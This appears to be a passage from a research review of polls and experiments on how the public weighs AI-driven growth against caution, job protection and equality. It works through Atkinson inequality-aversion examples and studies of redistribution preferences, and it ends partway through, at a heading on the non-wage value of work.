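Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast (76% against 54%). They were also more likely to stress the environment, while Republicans put more weight on growth and on competing with other countries. But the parties gave similar ratings to human control, protecting workers and innovation. The gap may have more to do with which party is in power than with lasting values. In late 2024, according to Rutgers, 56% of Democrats trusted AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. By September 2026, only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of it.

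Polls differ on which age group is more concerned about the pace of AI. In the AP-NORC survey, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. In the Economist/YouGov poll from May, the over-65s were the most likely of any age group to say AI is advancing too quickly, at 79%. The difference could come from the samples or from a real change over the summer, and two polls aren't enough to tell which.

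### When the question names a cost

Some pollsters have asked people to weigh caution against its drawbacks. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll that offered a choice between companies building AI slowly and getting it right the first time, "even if that delays breakthroughs", and building it quickly despite mistakes along the way. In the same year, Gallup asked people to weigh rules for safety and data security against developing AI as quickly as possible, and stated the drawback of each. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll that offered registered voters a careful approach or a rapid one that would keep the US ahead of countries like China. The question closest to a choice about growth is from January 2024, when Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* set the safety risks of AI against the prospect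 of better lives and richer economies.

The last column leaves out people who took neither side, because some polls offered a middle or "unsure" answer and others did not.

| Poll of Americans | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious | Fast | Cautious, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow down because of safety risks | Speed up for better lives and richer economies | 47% | 24% | 66% |
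| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% | 70% |
| Axios, May 2025 | Go slowly, even if breakthroughs come later | Go quickly, even with mistakes | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks | Develop rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | about 80% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Go as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | about 80% | 9% | 90% |

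In every row, more people choose caution than speed, but the margin is smallest when the question mentions richer economies. This is consistent with people caring about growth, although the evidence is thin. The Verasight poll is also the oldest, and Americans have become more pessimistic about AI and jobs since then. The wording of the fast option matters too. In Gallup's question, choosing it meant giving up rules for safety and data security, which few people want to do whatever they think of growth. Even there the parties were not far apart, with 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans choosing to keep the rules.

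In a King's College London survey, 66% of the British public said AI companies should be closely regulated, even if that slows development and innovation. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, said the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better. Bobby Duffy, who directs its Policy Institute, said the public's instinct was to move more carefully, with a majority favouring regulation and job protection over fast adoption. Both readings fit the figures, since someone can accept slower development in exchange for good rules without wanting it for its own sake.

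A deeper problem with "even if it slows development" is that people who already think AI is moving too fast would see slower development as a benefit. The phrase presents a tradeoff only to the minority who like the current pace or want a faster one. This may be why support holds up so well, whereas support for war in Iraq fell by 25 points when Pew's question mentioned casualties.

None of these questions gives an amount, either. Respondents may imagine that slower development means waiting an extra year for a better chatbot, or a cure arriving too late for a relative. None of the American questions in the table offers a choice between growth and jobs, which is the choice the forecasts for AI imply. A pollster could make the cost apply to nearly everyone by stating it in money, for example by asking whether the government should protect jobs threatened by AI even if the respondent's own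 household were $500 a year poorer than it otherwise would be.

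## What do people choose when gains and losses are shown together?

Several experiments come closer to testing this trade-off than the polls do, because they show people the gains and losses from automation side by side. But the gain was always a cheaper product, new jobs or "innovation" rather than growth itself, which limits what the results show about growth.

### What makes automation seem fair

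The most detailed figures come from a conjoint experiment by Magistro and colleagues, in which about 5,400 people judged a fictional firm introducing new computer technology. Before the change, the firm employed 200 high-skilled workers on $100,000 a year and 200 low-skilled workers on $30,000. Each respondent saw four tables showing jobs and pay for both groups after the change, along with the price of the firm's product. A $25,000 car, for example, might stay at that price or drop to $20,000 or $12,500. After each table, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "the company's decision to introduce the new technology is fair".

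In the average table, a firm grew while inequality among its workers rose. Its price fell by 21%. It hired 67 more high-skilled workers and raised their pay to $138,000, but it cut 100 low-skilled jobs and lowered the pay of the remaining low-skilled workers to $22,500. The firm's wage bill rose by half, from $26 million to $39 million, while the amount going to low-skilled workers fell from $6 million to about $2.3 million. The average rating was still 3.37, slightly on the "fair" side of the neutral 3.

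Price mattered most. Halving it raised the average rating by a third of a point, whatever happened to jobs and pay. The rating averaged 3.60 when the price halved, high-skilled jobs grew the most and low-skilled jobs fell the least. It averaged 3.09 when the price stayed the same, the firm added no high-skilled jobs and low-skilled jobs fell the most. If the effects add together, price accounts for about two-thirds of that gap. The rest reflects the difference between a firm that grows to 500 workers and one that shrinks to 250.

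This result does not mean that people care more about prices than jobs in general. A conjoint effect depends on how much the researcher varies each feature, and a 50% price cut is very large. The jobs also belonged to strangers, whereas anyone might buy a car. Magistro and colleagues suggest that prices weighed heavily because everybody pays them, and because the media cover automation's effect on prices much less than its effect on jobs, so the information was new to people. People may also have taken the price cut as a sign that the firm was sharing its savings, and rewarded the sharing as much as the lower price. French firms that use generative AI do not plan significant price cuts, so the gain that swayed people most in this experiment may be slow to arrive.

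People were also sensitive to pay cuts but not to pay rises. Magistro and colleagues link this to prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. But the cuts fell on workers earning $30,000, while the rises went to workers earning $100,000, so respondents may have cared more about the lower-paid group out of inequality aversion. The study's design cannot separate the two explanations.

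Every group in the wider study read something about automation, so the gap between people who read only about losses and those who read a vague text about both gains and losses doesn't show whether the first text lowered opinions of automation or the second raised them. Even the people who read only about losses leaned slightly towards calling the decision fair. The researchers chose the four countries because they were similar. All are English-speaking market economies that had already lost much of their routine work. The survey also predates ChatGPT and covered only assembly and factory jobs, so office workers who now feel threatened by AI might answer differently.

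Shoppers may worry even less than survey respondents about who made a product. *Creative destruction* (2026) reports an experiment in which games made entirely by AI competed in a market with games made by amateurs and professionals. The AI games did better than both, even when the researchers made it obvious that no human was involved. The human producers had expected to win. Shoppers can think that a firm treated its workers badly and still prefer its product, so this result is compatible with what people say about fairness. But it suggests that public unease about automation may do little to slow it through what people buy.

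### Jobs against privacy, bias and safety

Job loss is only one of the things people dislike about AI. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, tested how much economic effects count when people can also see whether a system misuses data or discriminates. In 2019, 932 respondents in Germany, the UK, Chile, China and India each read descriptions of five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the authorities should ban. The descriptions varied at random on seven features. Two were economic: whether the algorithm put the jobs of the respondent and people like them at risk, and whether it created new jobs. The others were privacy, discrimination, how easy the algorithm was to understand, where it would operate, and whether it made choices between people and things.

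The table shows, in percentage points, how much four of these features changed the chance that people chose to ban an algorithm, compared with an algorithm without that feature.

| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk to the respondent's own job | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
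| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

Chance could explain Chile's −3, China's +4 and India's +2. India's job-risk figure is for a "somewhat high" risk. The first two rows are the closest this experiment comes to a trade-off. New jobs for society in general lowered the demand for a ban by roughly as much as a threat to the respondent's own job raised it, and by more in the UK and China. People evidently gave a lot of weight to jobs that would go to others.

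Ethical features mattered more in richer countries. In Germany, the two ethical rows total 39 points and the two economic rows 28, while in China the totals are 13 and 20. The economic effects varied much less between countries than the ethical ones. Ehret also predicted demand for a ban on algorithms with different combinations of features. For an algorithm that shared data without consent, discriminated, weighed people against money and could not be understood, predicted demand was at least average in every country, even if the algorithm created jobs and threatened none. For an algorithm that had none of these ethical problems but destroyed jobs and created none, predicted demand was about average in four countries and below average in Germany.

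Ehret concludes from this that ethical doubts vastly outweigh economic benefits. But the bad package combined four ethical faults against only two economic features, so the comparison partly reflects how many features each side had. The samples were also small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and came from panels that anyone could join. Most of the Indian respondents were urban, educated men. Respondents also had to ban one algorithm in every pair, so their answers show which one they found worse but not whether they wanted either banned.

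In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg put a related choice to about 15 times as many people, in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents compared nine pairs of regulatory proposals, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

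Before answering the workplace questions, which are the most relevant to growth, people read that some see workplace AI as a way to raise productivity and economic growth, while others fear it could replace many jobs. Safety proposals then won by about 12 points, as they did in the experiment as a whole, and by slightly more in the warfare questions. Whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules made no clear difference in the workplace questions.

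The safety advantage varied much more between countries than between topics. Across all three topics, it was 22 points in the UK, 21 in Germany, 17 in the US, 14 in South Africa, 9 in Brazil, 3 in India and 1 in China. The figures for India and China are too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Lundgren and Tallberg think that people in these two countries may want growth from technology more, because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of development. National income can't be the whole explanation, since South Africa and China are both upper-middle-income countries but are 13 points apart. Chinese respondents still supported regulating AI, and their average support was the highest of the seven countries, at 5.6 out of 7.

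The preference for safety was also milder when people rated each proposal separately. On a scale from 1 to 7, the safety proposals scored only 0.2 points higher than the innovation proposals, which themselves scored above the midpoint. Most people seem to like both aims but lean towards safety when they have to choose. That lean was 8.5 points weaker among respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job than among those with none of the three. People with all three are probably over-represented among those who write AI policy.

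Many respondents did not read carefully. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, and people chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, an effect about as large as that of safety. The order was random, so this habit can't create a false preference for safety, and the preference was slightly stronger among those who passed the check. The result for India is less certain because people with little schooling made up only 5% of the sample there, and the weighting that corrects for this makes a few respondents each count as much as 17 ordinary ones.

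### Do warnings change what people want done?

If people find automation fairer when they see its gains, they might also want the government to do less about it. Magistro and colleagues tested this with eight policies: more social spending, a basic income, job guarantees, retraining, a tax on automation, limits on skilled immigration, limits on unskilled immigration, and limits on trade. The three groups gave nearly identical answers, liking retraining best and limits on skilled immigration and trade least. The researchers had expected people who read only about losses to favour protecting jobs, and people who saw the full figures to favour retraining.

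This fits several earlier experiments that Magistro and colleagues review. Respondents usually read about one firm that replaces workers with machines, then say which policies they support. Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) found no change in policy preferences among Americans, and Jeffrey (2021) found that a simulated automation shock did not increase support for redistribution in the UK. Ladreit (2022) found that reading about automation made people more likely to think firms were justified in automating but did not change their views on redistribution.

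There are some exceptions. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) found that automation shocks raised demand for protection from foreign trade, though less than trade shocks did. Jeffrey found that politicised language about automation made people more likely to see the resulting inequality as unfair, which raised support for redistribution. More recently, Anelli and colleagues had workers watch a language model do the main task of their occupation, which changed their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

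The warnings may have produced null results because most people already expect machines to destroy jobs, so one more story about a factory changes little. Support for retraining is also so broad that it may have little room to rise. And a story about one firm gives people no reason to change their views on national policy, which they may have formed long ago along party lines. This last explanation suggests a test in which people read about AI's effects on the whole economy.

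Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 of them read no speech, and the rest read one of three by a fictitious politician. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain, described both outcomes and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Those who read a speech could continue only after correctly answering questions about it.

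Among those who read nothing, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The table gives the change caused by each speech, in percentage points.

| Effect of the speech on the share who... | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| give job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| are willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear change |

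The balanced speech comes closest here to showing gains and losses together. It increased demand for intervention by 4.0 points, about two-fifths less than the 6.7-point increase from the pessimistic speech. The speeches made different promises as well as different predictions, so the promises may account for part of the effect.

The speeches had less clear effects on support for particular policies. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. An argument for AI should not make people want more redistribution, so the most likely explanation is that any speech about AI makes people more willing to say they support policies. But the optimistic and balanced speeches also raised support for innovation tax credits by over 3 points, and support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

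Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a clearer shift in opinion on environmental arguments. Among 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI-enabled technology. People may have firmer views on AI and jobs than on AI and energy, which would make messages about jobs less persuasive.

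### Why AI had not divided voters

By late 2024, the main parties in the US, Germany and Italy gave AI little space in their Facebook posts and election programmes. Battiston and colleagues wanted to know why, given that two-thirds of voters expected AI to reduce employment and most wanted politicians to act. They measured division by giving respondents three Change.org petitions, one matching each speech, and checking whether people moved towards the optimistic and pessimistic ones.

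The speeches moved people towards the middle rather than reinforcing the views they already held. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and the other two speeches raised concern about job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic speech raised the share choosing the balanced one by 4 percentage points, and the balanced speech raised it by 6.

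A speech about AI wins a politician few committed supporters, and an optimistic or balanced speech makes people slightly less willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues add that nobody knows yet who the long-term winners and losers will be, so parties cannot tell which voters to appeal to. They also cite earlier work in which promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation than when it was immigration or offshoring.

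The petitions also offer a rare chance to compare what people say in surveys with what they do. Nearly 43% of respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% (320 people) did so when they got a link at the end of the questionnaire. Some of those who didn't follow through may have just wanted to finish, as the link came well after the question. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

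The effects of the speeches didn't last. When the researchers contacted 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the groups no longer differed on whether politicians should intervene or on any specific policy. The initial effects were about twice as large among people who made few mistakes in the comprehension questions, so the first results may understate how much a speech affects attentive readers. Some subgroups did become more divided after reading a speech, including people over 65, people outside work and education, and people in jobs that AI could affect most. Among the over-65s, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 8 points.

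The 2024 experiment shows why politicians then had little to gain from making AI a party issue, but it can't show whether that is still true. By September 2026, American Democrats and Republicans were clearly divided on the pace of AI but not on protecting workers, the issue where a split would matter most for the trade-off with growth.

### Growth as the price

We have not found an experiment in which people must give up national growth from AI to get more equality or stability, though one may exist. Vesely and Amaris (2025), in *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, asked 750 people to choose between income distributions when AI had or had not caused the initial gap. This tests views on redistribution more than on growth. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) comes closer to this trade-off in its design, which describes economic policies by randomly varied forecasts of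 their effects on growth, inequality, unemployment, inflation, public debt, the environment and financial stability. But its respondents were language models playing ministers, and the policies were unrelated to AI.

Two other experiments are under way. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered study of 1,500 people, some of whom would watch a video on how technology can replace workers and others a video on how it can make them more productive. A random half would also learn, just before answering questions about taxing capital, that AI may raise the returns to owning assets, which are concentrated among wealthier households. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* describes a trial that tells some people about disruption to jobs and others about new opportunities. Neither study had published results when its registration entry was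 written, and in neither registered design do people weigh a given amount of growth against a given amount of something else.

Until somebody runs that experiment, we have to rely on existing ones, some of which are better substitutes than others. The best is Magistro and colleagues' study of a firm, because it showed people amounts for both gains and losses, and because falling prices are one way growth reaches households. Its main lesson is probably that people object less to job losses when they can see a benefit that might reach them. But respondents give up nothing when they rate a decision as fair, and one firm's cheaper cars are a much smaller benefit than a faster-growing economy. People may also think a firm's decision is fair and still want the government to slow the technology down, as the unchanged policy views in the same study suggest.

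"Innovation" is a weaker substitute. Some people will take it to mean higher living standards, others new medicines, and others larger profits for technology companies. "Safety" is just as vague, and in a question about the workplace it could cover anything from robot accidents to job loss. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals also don't state how much innovation the country would lose by putting safety first, so the 12-point advantage doesn't show how much people would give up for safety. Ehret's respondents did see a definite economic gain, but it was in jobs. Someone who accepts an algorithm that destroys some jobs and creates others may care only about employment, not growth.

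These differences make it hard to predict what the missing experiment would find. People were more willing to compromise when the gain was a lower price than when it was an abstract aim, so they might reject "one more point of GDP growth" but accept the same gain expressed as household income. A researcher could take the amounts from economists' forecasts for the US in 2050. In those forecasts, the median household receives about $8,100 more a year under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, but the labour force is smaller and wealth is more concentrated. Respondents could choose between the two futures, and the researcher could then vary each amount until people changed their minds.

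## How much income would people give up for a more equal society?

Researchers have asked the public to choose between societies, typically a richer, more unequal country and a poorer, more equal one. The answers show how much average income people would give up for equality, though the questions are about income in general, not AI. Economists compare the results using a scale of inequality aversion that Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970.

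### Putting a number on inequality aversion

The Atkinson measure starts from the equally distributed equivalent income. This is the amount that, if everyone earned exactly that much, would be as good for society as the actual, unequal incomes:

equivalent income = [average of *y*^(1 − *e*)]^(1/(1 − *e*))

Here *y* is each person's income and *e* is the degree of inequality aversion. At *e* = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the geometric mean instead, which for two people is the square root of the product of their incomes.

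The value of *e* sets how much an extra dollar counts for people at different incomes. At *e* = 0, it counts the same whoever gets it, and the equivalent income is the average. At *e* = 1, a dollar for someone on $40,000 counts twice as much as a dollar for someone on $80,000, and at *e* = 3 it counts eight times as much. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) explain in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* that someone with *e* = 3 would approve of taking $8 from the richer person to give the poorer one $1, even if the other $7 were wasted.

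Suppose a country can choose between fast and slower AI growth. Under fast growth, 90% of people earn $42,000 and 10% earn $420,000, for an average of $79,800. Under slower growth, 90% earn $48,000 and 10% earn $250,000, for an average of $68,200. At *e* = 0.5, the equivalent income is the average of the square roots of people's incomes, squared. Under fast growth, that is (0.9 × 204.9 + 0.1 × 648.1)², or about $62,100. At *e* = 1, the equivalent income under fast growth is 42,000^0.9 × 420,000^0.1, or about $52,900.

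| Inequality aversion (*e*) | Equivalent income, fast growth | Equivalent income, slower growth | Better society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $79,800 | $68,200 | Fast |
| 0.5 | $62,100 | $61,100 | Fast, narrowly |
| 1 | $52,900 | $56,600 | Slower |
| 2 | $46,200 | $52,200 | Slower |
| 3 | $44,200 | $50,500 | Slower |

Faster growth ranks higher until inequality aversion, *e*, reaches just under 0.6. Anyone more averse to inequality than that should prefer slower growth, even though it reduces average income by 15%.

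Nine people in ten earn $6,000 more under slower growth, so most would have a reason to prefer it even if they didn't care about inequality. The measure leaves out this self-interest, because it ranks societies without regard to who holds which position. The example also assumes that the government does not redistribute income. If it took $54,000 a year from each high earner under fast growth and divided the money among everybody else, they would have the same $48,000 as under slower growth, and the high earners would still keep $366,000.

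### How much aversion is reasonable?

Fleurbaey and Zambrano test values of *e* with a thought experiment. Ana and Ben each earn, say, $50,000, and Ben's income can rise without limit if Ana's falls. How far can Ana's income fall before society is worse off?

When *e* is above 1, each person adds *y*^(1 − *e*)/(1 − *e*) to social welfare, a negative number that rises towards zero as income grows but never reaches it. However rich Ben becomes, his gain cannot exceed the distance from his starting point to zero. Ana's loss, which his gain must offset, cannot exceed that distance either, so her income cannot fall below 2^(1/(1 − *e*)) times its starting level. This minimum is $12,500 at *e* = 1.5, $25,000 at *e* = 2 and about $35,400 at *e* = 3.

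At *e* = 1 or below, there is no floor under Ana's income. At *e* = 0.5, she could lose all of it and society would be no worse off once Ben's income reached $200,000. Fleurbaey and Zambrano find it hard to defend sacrificing everything a person has for the sake of a billionaire, and they note that applied research often uses values of 0.5 and 1. By their argument, the society with slower growth is the better one in the example.

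High values also have awkward consequences, and how reasonable they seem depends partly on how a researcher presents them. An aversion of 2 means that wasting 75% of a small transfer is acceptable if the recipient has half the donor's income, which sounds like a lot. But it also follows from a rule that many people would find moderate, under which a transfer is fair if the richer person gives up the same percentage of income as the poorer one gains.

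### Wellbeing is not income

Most attempts to measure the public's aversion to inequality use questions about money. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked about life satisfaction instead, because income doesn't capture how illness or job loss affects people. They surveyed 2,068 UK adults through YouGov in August 2025. Respondents rated their own lives from 0 to 10 and read how the rest of the population answers. They then said how valuable it would be to help somebody move up one point from each level of the scale, relative to a value of 100 for a move from 2 to 3. The median respondent valued a move from 4 to 5 at 80, from 6 to 7 at 69 and from 9 to 10 at 49. The answers overall fit an aversion of 0.48.

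The 0.48 estimate measures aversion to unequal wellbeing, not unequal income, so putting it into the example would wrongly suggest that the British public narrowly prefers fast growth. An extra $1,000 probably raises the satisfaction of someone on $420,000 less than that of someone on $42,000, so a person who doesn't mind unequal wellbeing may still want more equal incomes. If a 1% raise adds the same amount of satisfaction at every income, zero aversion to unequal wellbeing amounts to *e* = 1 for income. Any aversion to unequal wellbeing then raises *e* above 1, which favors slower growth in the example.

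The Layard and Oparina estimates differ between groups. Aversion was 0.55 among people aged 18 to 34 and 0.36 among those over 55, and it was higher among men (0.49) than women (0.38). It was higher in households with incomes of £60,000 or more (0.54) than in those below £20,000 (0.44), although earlier studies of income inequality found the opposite pattern. People who rated their own lives 10 out of 10 had an aversion of only 0.14.

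Some of these gaps may come from how hard the questions were. About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and their estimated aversion was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. People who struggled tended to give every step the same value, which the formula treats as not caring about inequality. Better-educated respondents found the questions clearer, and they usually earn more, so the gap in aversion between income groups may partly reflect how well people understood the questions. Layard and Oparina think this confusion also makes their overall figure too low.

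The estimate depends even more on the kind of question asked. Layard and Oparina report that studies of income usually find an aversion between 0.1 and 0.5 when participants decide whether to take money from a richer person and give part of it to a poorer one. When participants choose between whole societies, the result is between 1 and more than 3. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite averages of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. In the example, answers to the first kind of question favour fast growth, while answers to the second favour slower growth.

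Questions about societies may produce higher numbers because people imagine ending up at the bottom, and so express fear of risk as well as concern for others. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. They asked 300 people in the UK to choose between certain and uncertain outcomes for their own lives, and between societies with different spreads of life satisfaction, without knowing their own place in them. Most were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, so fear of risk is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The participants were also far more averse to inequality than the YouGov respondents. If lifting someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, lifting someone from 8 to 10 was worth between 2 and 12 to them, depending on the calculation, and more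 than 50 to the YouGov respondents. The participants' aversion to inequality was unrelated to their political views.

### The price of equality in dollars

Two American choice experiments estimated how much income people would give up for a more equal society. In Lara and Shores's *Measuring Preferences for Income Equality and Income Mobility*, 1,249 people each chose between two invented societies four times from May to July 2021. The descriptions listed the average income of the bottom fifth, the middle three-fifths, the top fifth and the whole society, the ratio of top to bottom incomes (the 90/10 ratio), and the share of children from the poorest fifth who leave it as adults. These features varied at random, so a more equal society was as likely to be richer as poorer, and respondents had no reason to reject equality on the assumption that it makes a country poorer.

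On average, respondents would give up $2,744 of average income to lower the 90/10 ratio by one point. Democrats would give up $3,249, independents $2,970 and Republicans $2,029. In the AI example, slower growth cuts the ratio of top to bottom incomes from 10 to 5.2. At these rates, the average respondent would give up about $13,100 for that reduction, more than the $11,600 it costs, but Republicans would give up only about $9,700. The calculation is rough because, in the model that Lara and Shores fitted to the answers, people would give up more income for each one-point reduction in richer and more equal societies. Republicans could therefore prefer slower growth too.

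Individuals differed far more than the parties did. Each person also made a series of three choices, with the terms of each depending on the previous answer. A quarter would give up nothing for a one-point cut in the ratio, and another quarter would give up at least $9,343. About two-thirds of those who would give up nothing for equality would still give up some average income to help more poor children move up.

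Respondents cared mainly about raising low incomes. They would take $4,414 from the income of the middle group to add $1,000 to that of the bottom fifth, but only $56 to add $1,000 to that of the top fifth. Democrats and Republicans valued gains at the bottom about equally and disagreed mainly about the top. Because the middle group is three times as large as the bottom fifth, the first trade would take 13 times as much in total from the middle as it would give to the poor. Respondents may have compared the listed amounts without thinking about the size of the groups, in which case the $4,414 estimate is too high.

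Self-interest had little effect on respondents' choices. Those told they would never live in these societies would give up nearly the same amount of income for equality as those told that they or someone they knew might. Even middle-income respondents would reduce middle incomes to raise those at the bottom.

Americans seemed more divided in Lara and Shores's earlier experiment, *Identifying Preferences for Equal College Access, Income, and Income Equality*. In January 2017, 999 people would on average have given up $1,747 to cut the 90/10 ratio from 9.6 to 8.6. Democrats would have given up nearly three times as much as Republicans, who would have given up almost nothing. The higher amount in 2021 doesn't show that Americans came to care more about equality, because the two surveys used different samples and questions. Republicans may have been willing to give up more in 2021 because only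 that survey listed the income of the poorest fifth.

Both samples came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, so some answers may be careless. In 2021, 63% to 79% of respondents answered each comprehension question correctly, and those who got more right would give up more income for equality. A larger worry is that people may want a more equal society without wanting the government to create one. Lara and Shores warn that Republicans' support might shrink, perhaps to zero, if a question mentioned government intervention.

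### Growth against equality in tax plans

An experiment on tax plans did include the government. For *Inequality, Efficiency, and Taxation*, Arenas, Foremny and Sorribas-Navarro (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, Spain and the United States, showing each person eight pairs of plans. The researchers had registered the study as *Balancing Progressivity and Efficiency* and planned the fieldwork for September 2024. Each plan listed income tax rates for six income groups, the change in tax revenue, what the government would do with the money, and expected economic growth in five years, from −2% to 7%. The researchers calculated each plan's after-tax Gini coefficient from its tax rates.

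The table shows how many percentage points of growth respondents would give up to lower the Gini coefficient by one point (0.01), judging by their ratings of the plans.

| Comparison | Brazil | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Plans that raise the same revenue | 1.0 | 1.3 | – |
| Plans that also cost the respondent the same tax | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The first American figure and the last Spanish one could be due to chance. The US cell is empty because the slides repeat Brazil's numbers there, including the sample size, which looks like a copying error. The researchers' headline result, one point of growth for one point of Gini, therefore lacks support for the United States.

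Plans that reduced inequality usually raised taxes, which respondents disliked, so in the first row they appear willing to give up little income for equality. But among plans that raise the same revenue, those that tax the rich more take less from most other people. In Spain, most of the apparent preference for equality in the second row disappears once the respondent's own tax bill is held constant, so Spaniards seem to have liked paying less tax at least as much as they liked equality.

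The meaning of the rates also depends on whether people understood growth "in 5 years" as one extra point in total or one extra point every year, which adds up to about five times as much. On the first reading, the AI example is close to a tie at a rate of one for one, because fast growth makes average income 17% higher and the Gini coefficient 16 points higher (0.43 against 0.27). Lower rates favour fast growth, unlike the 2021 American experiment. The results may differ partly because the American respondents saw what the poor would earn, while these respondents saw what they themselves would pay.

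The average rate may not describe many voters. Sorribas-Navarro, in a conference summary of the experiment, reports that the people who care about growth are not the same people who care about progressive taxes. If so, a government that trades growth for equality is choosing between groups of voters more than carrying out a compromise that most of them share.

### Do people object to inequality or to unfairness?

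The Atkinson measure depends only on how unequal incomes are, so it treats a lottery winner and a surgeon with the same income alike. Most people judge the two differently. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), business students decided how to split earnings between pairs of workers. When luck had decided the earnings, their splits had an average Gini coefficient of 0.43. They redistributed much less when performance had decided the earnings. They also did so when redistribution carried an efficiency cost, which raised the coefficient to 0.64.

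The public also rewards effort, but may care less about efficiency. *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research, most of it from Western countries, and found little evidence that the cost of redistribution deters people from supporting it. It classes 39% of respondents as "opportunity meritocrats", who want to equalise people's chances but accept unequal results. Another 35% are libertarians, who want no redistribution, and 26% are egalitarians, who want to equalise results.

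In one experiment, Americans from the top and bottom income fifths could transfer money from a real entrepreneur earning over $100,000 to a real person earning under $10,000. Respondents transferred 3.7 percentage points less if the poorer person worked under six hours a day, and 2.1 points less if the entrepreneur worked more than ten. Whether the entrepreneur's firm had over 1,000 employees or more than 180 patents made no real difference. This suggests that pointing to the innovation or jobs behind large AI fortunes may do little to justify them to the public.

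People also consider high incomes fairer when they come from complex rather than routine work, and would tax them at rates up to 5.3 percentage points lower, according to Hope, Limberg and Weber's *Technological Change and Preferences for Redistribution* (2023). If AI takes over complex work, that argument for high pay gets weaker, because more of the income would come from owning the AI system.

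AI-driven inequality could therefore look especially unfair. A translator can lose her job to a language model while working as hard as ever, and an investor who bought chip shares early did not work harder than one who bought bank shares. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) cites evidence that people consider results achieved with AI less deserved and give AI users less credit even when their performance improves.

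Vesely and Amaris found that their 750 respondents chose more equal income distributions when AI had caused the initial gap than when it had not. They call the shift "not dramatic" and do not think that it alone calls for a fundamental change in redistributive policy. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they found the effect by trying many comparisons.

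The shift may be modest because people can agree that AI caused the inequality and still disagree about whether the winners deserve their gains. Some respondents may picture a programmer who learned to use a new tool, and others a shareholder who did nothing. A modest shift could still change the choice of people who are close to indifferent. In the AI example, fast growth leads by only $1,000 at *e* = 0.5, so a move to 0.6 reverses the choice, while someone who starts at 0.2 or 2 would need a much larger change.

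*Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work* (Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned UK experiment to separate some of these cases. Workers would either count zeros in a grid of numbers or write a children's story, with or without a chatbot. One worker in each pair would provisionally earn €6 and the other nothing, and other participants could then redistribute the money. The researchers expect AI use to make people less tolerant of the gap in creative work, where it may look like cheating, but not in routine work, where it may look like skill with a useful tool.

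Perceived unfairness can also change what people want from government. Jeffrey (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, found that politicised language about automation raised support for redistribution, with the largest increase among more-educated respondents, whom automation may increasingly affect.

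## How much is work worth to people beyond its pay?

A worker who loses her job to AI can be worse off even if the government fully replaces her wage. One way to measure that loss in dollars is to find the lowest guaranteed income for which she would have quit. If she earned $60,000 a year and would have quit only for $70,000 or more, the job was worth $10,000 a year to her beyond its pay. If she would have quit for $50,000, the job apart from its pay was a net burden to her.

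### The price of quitting

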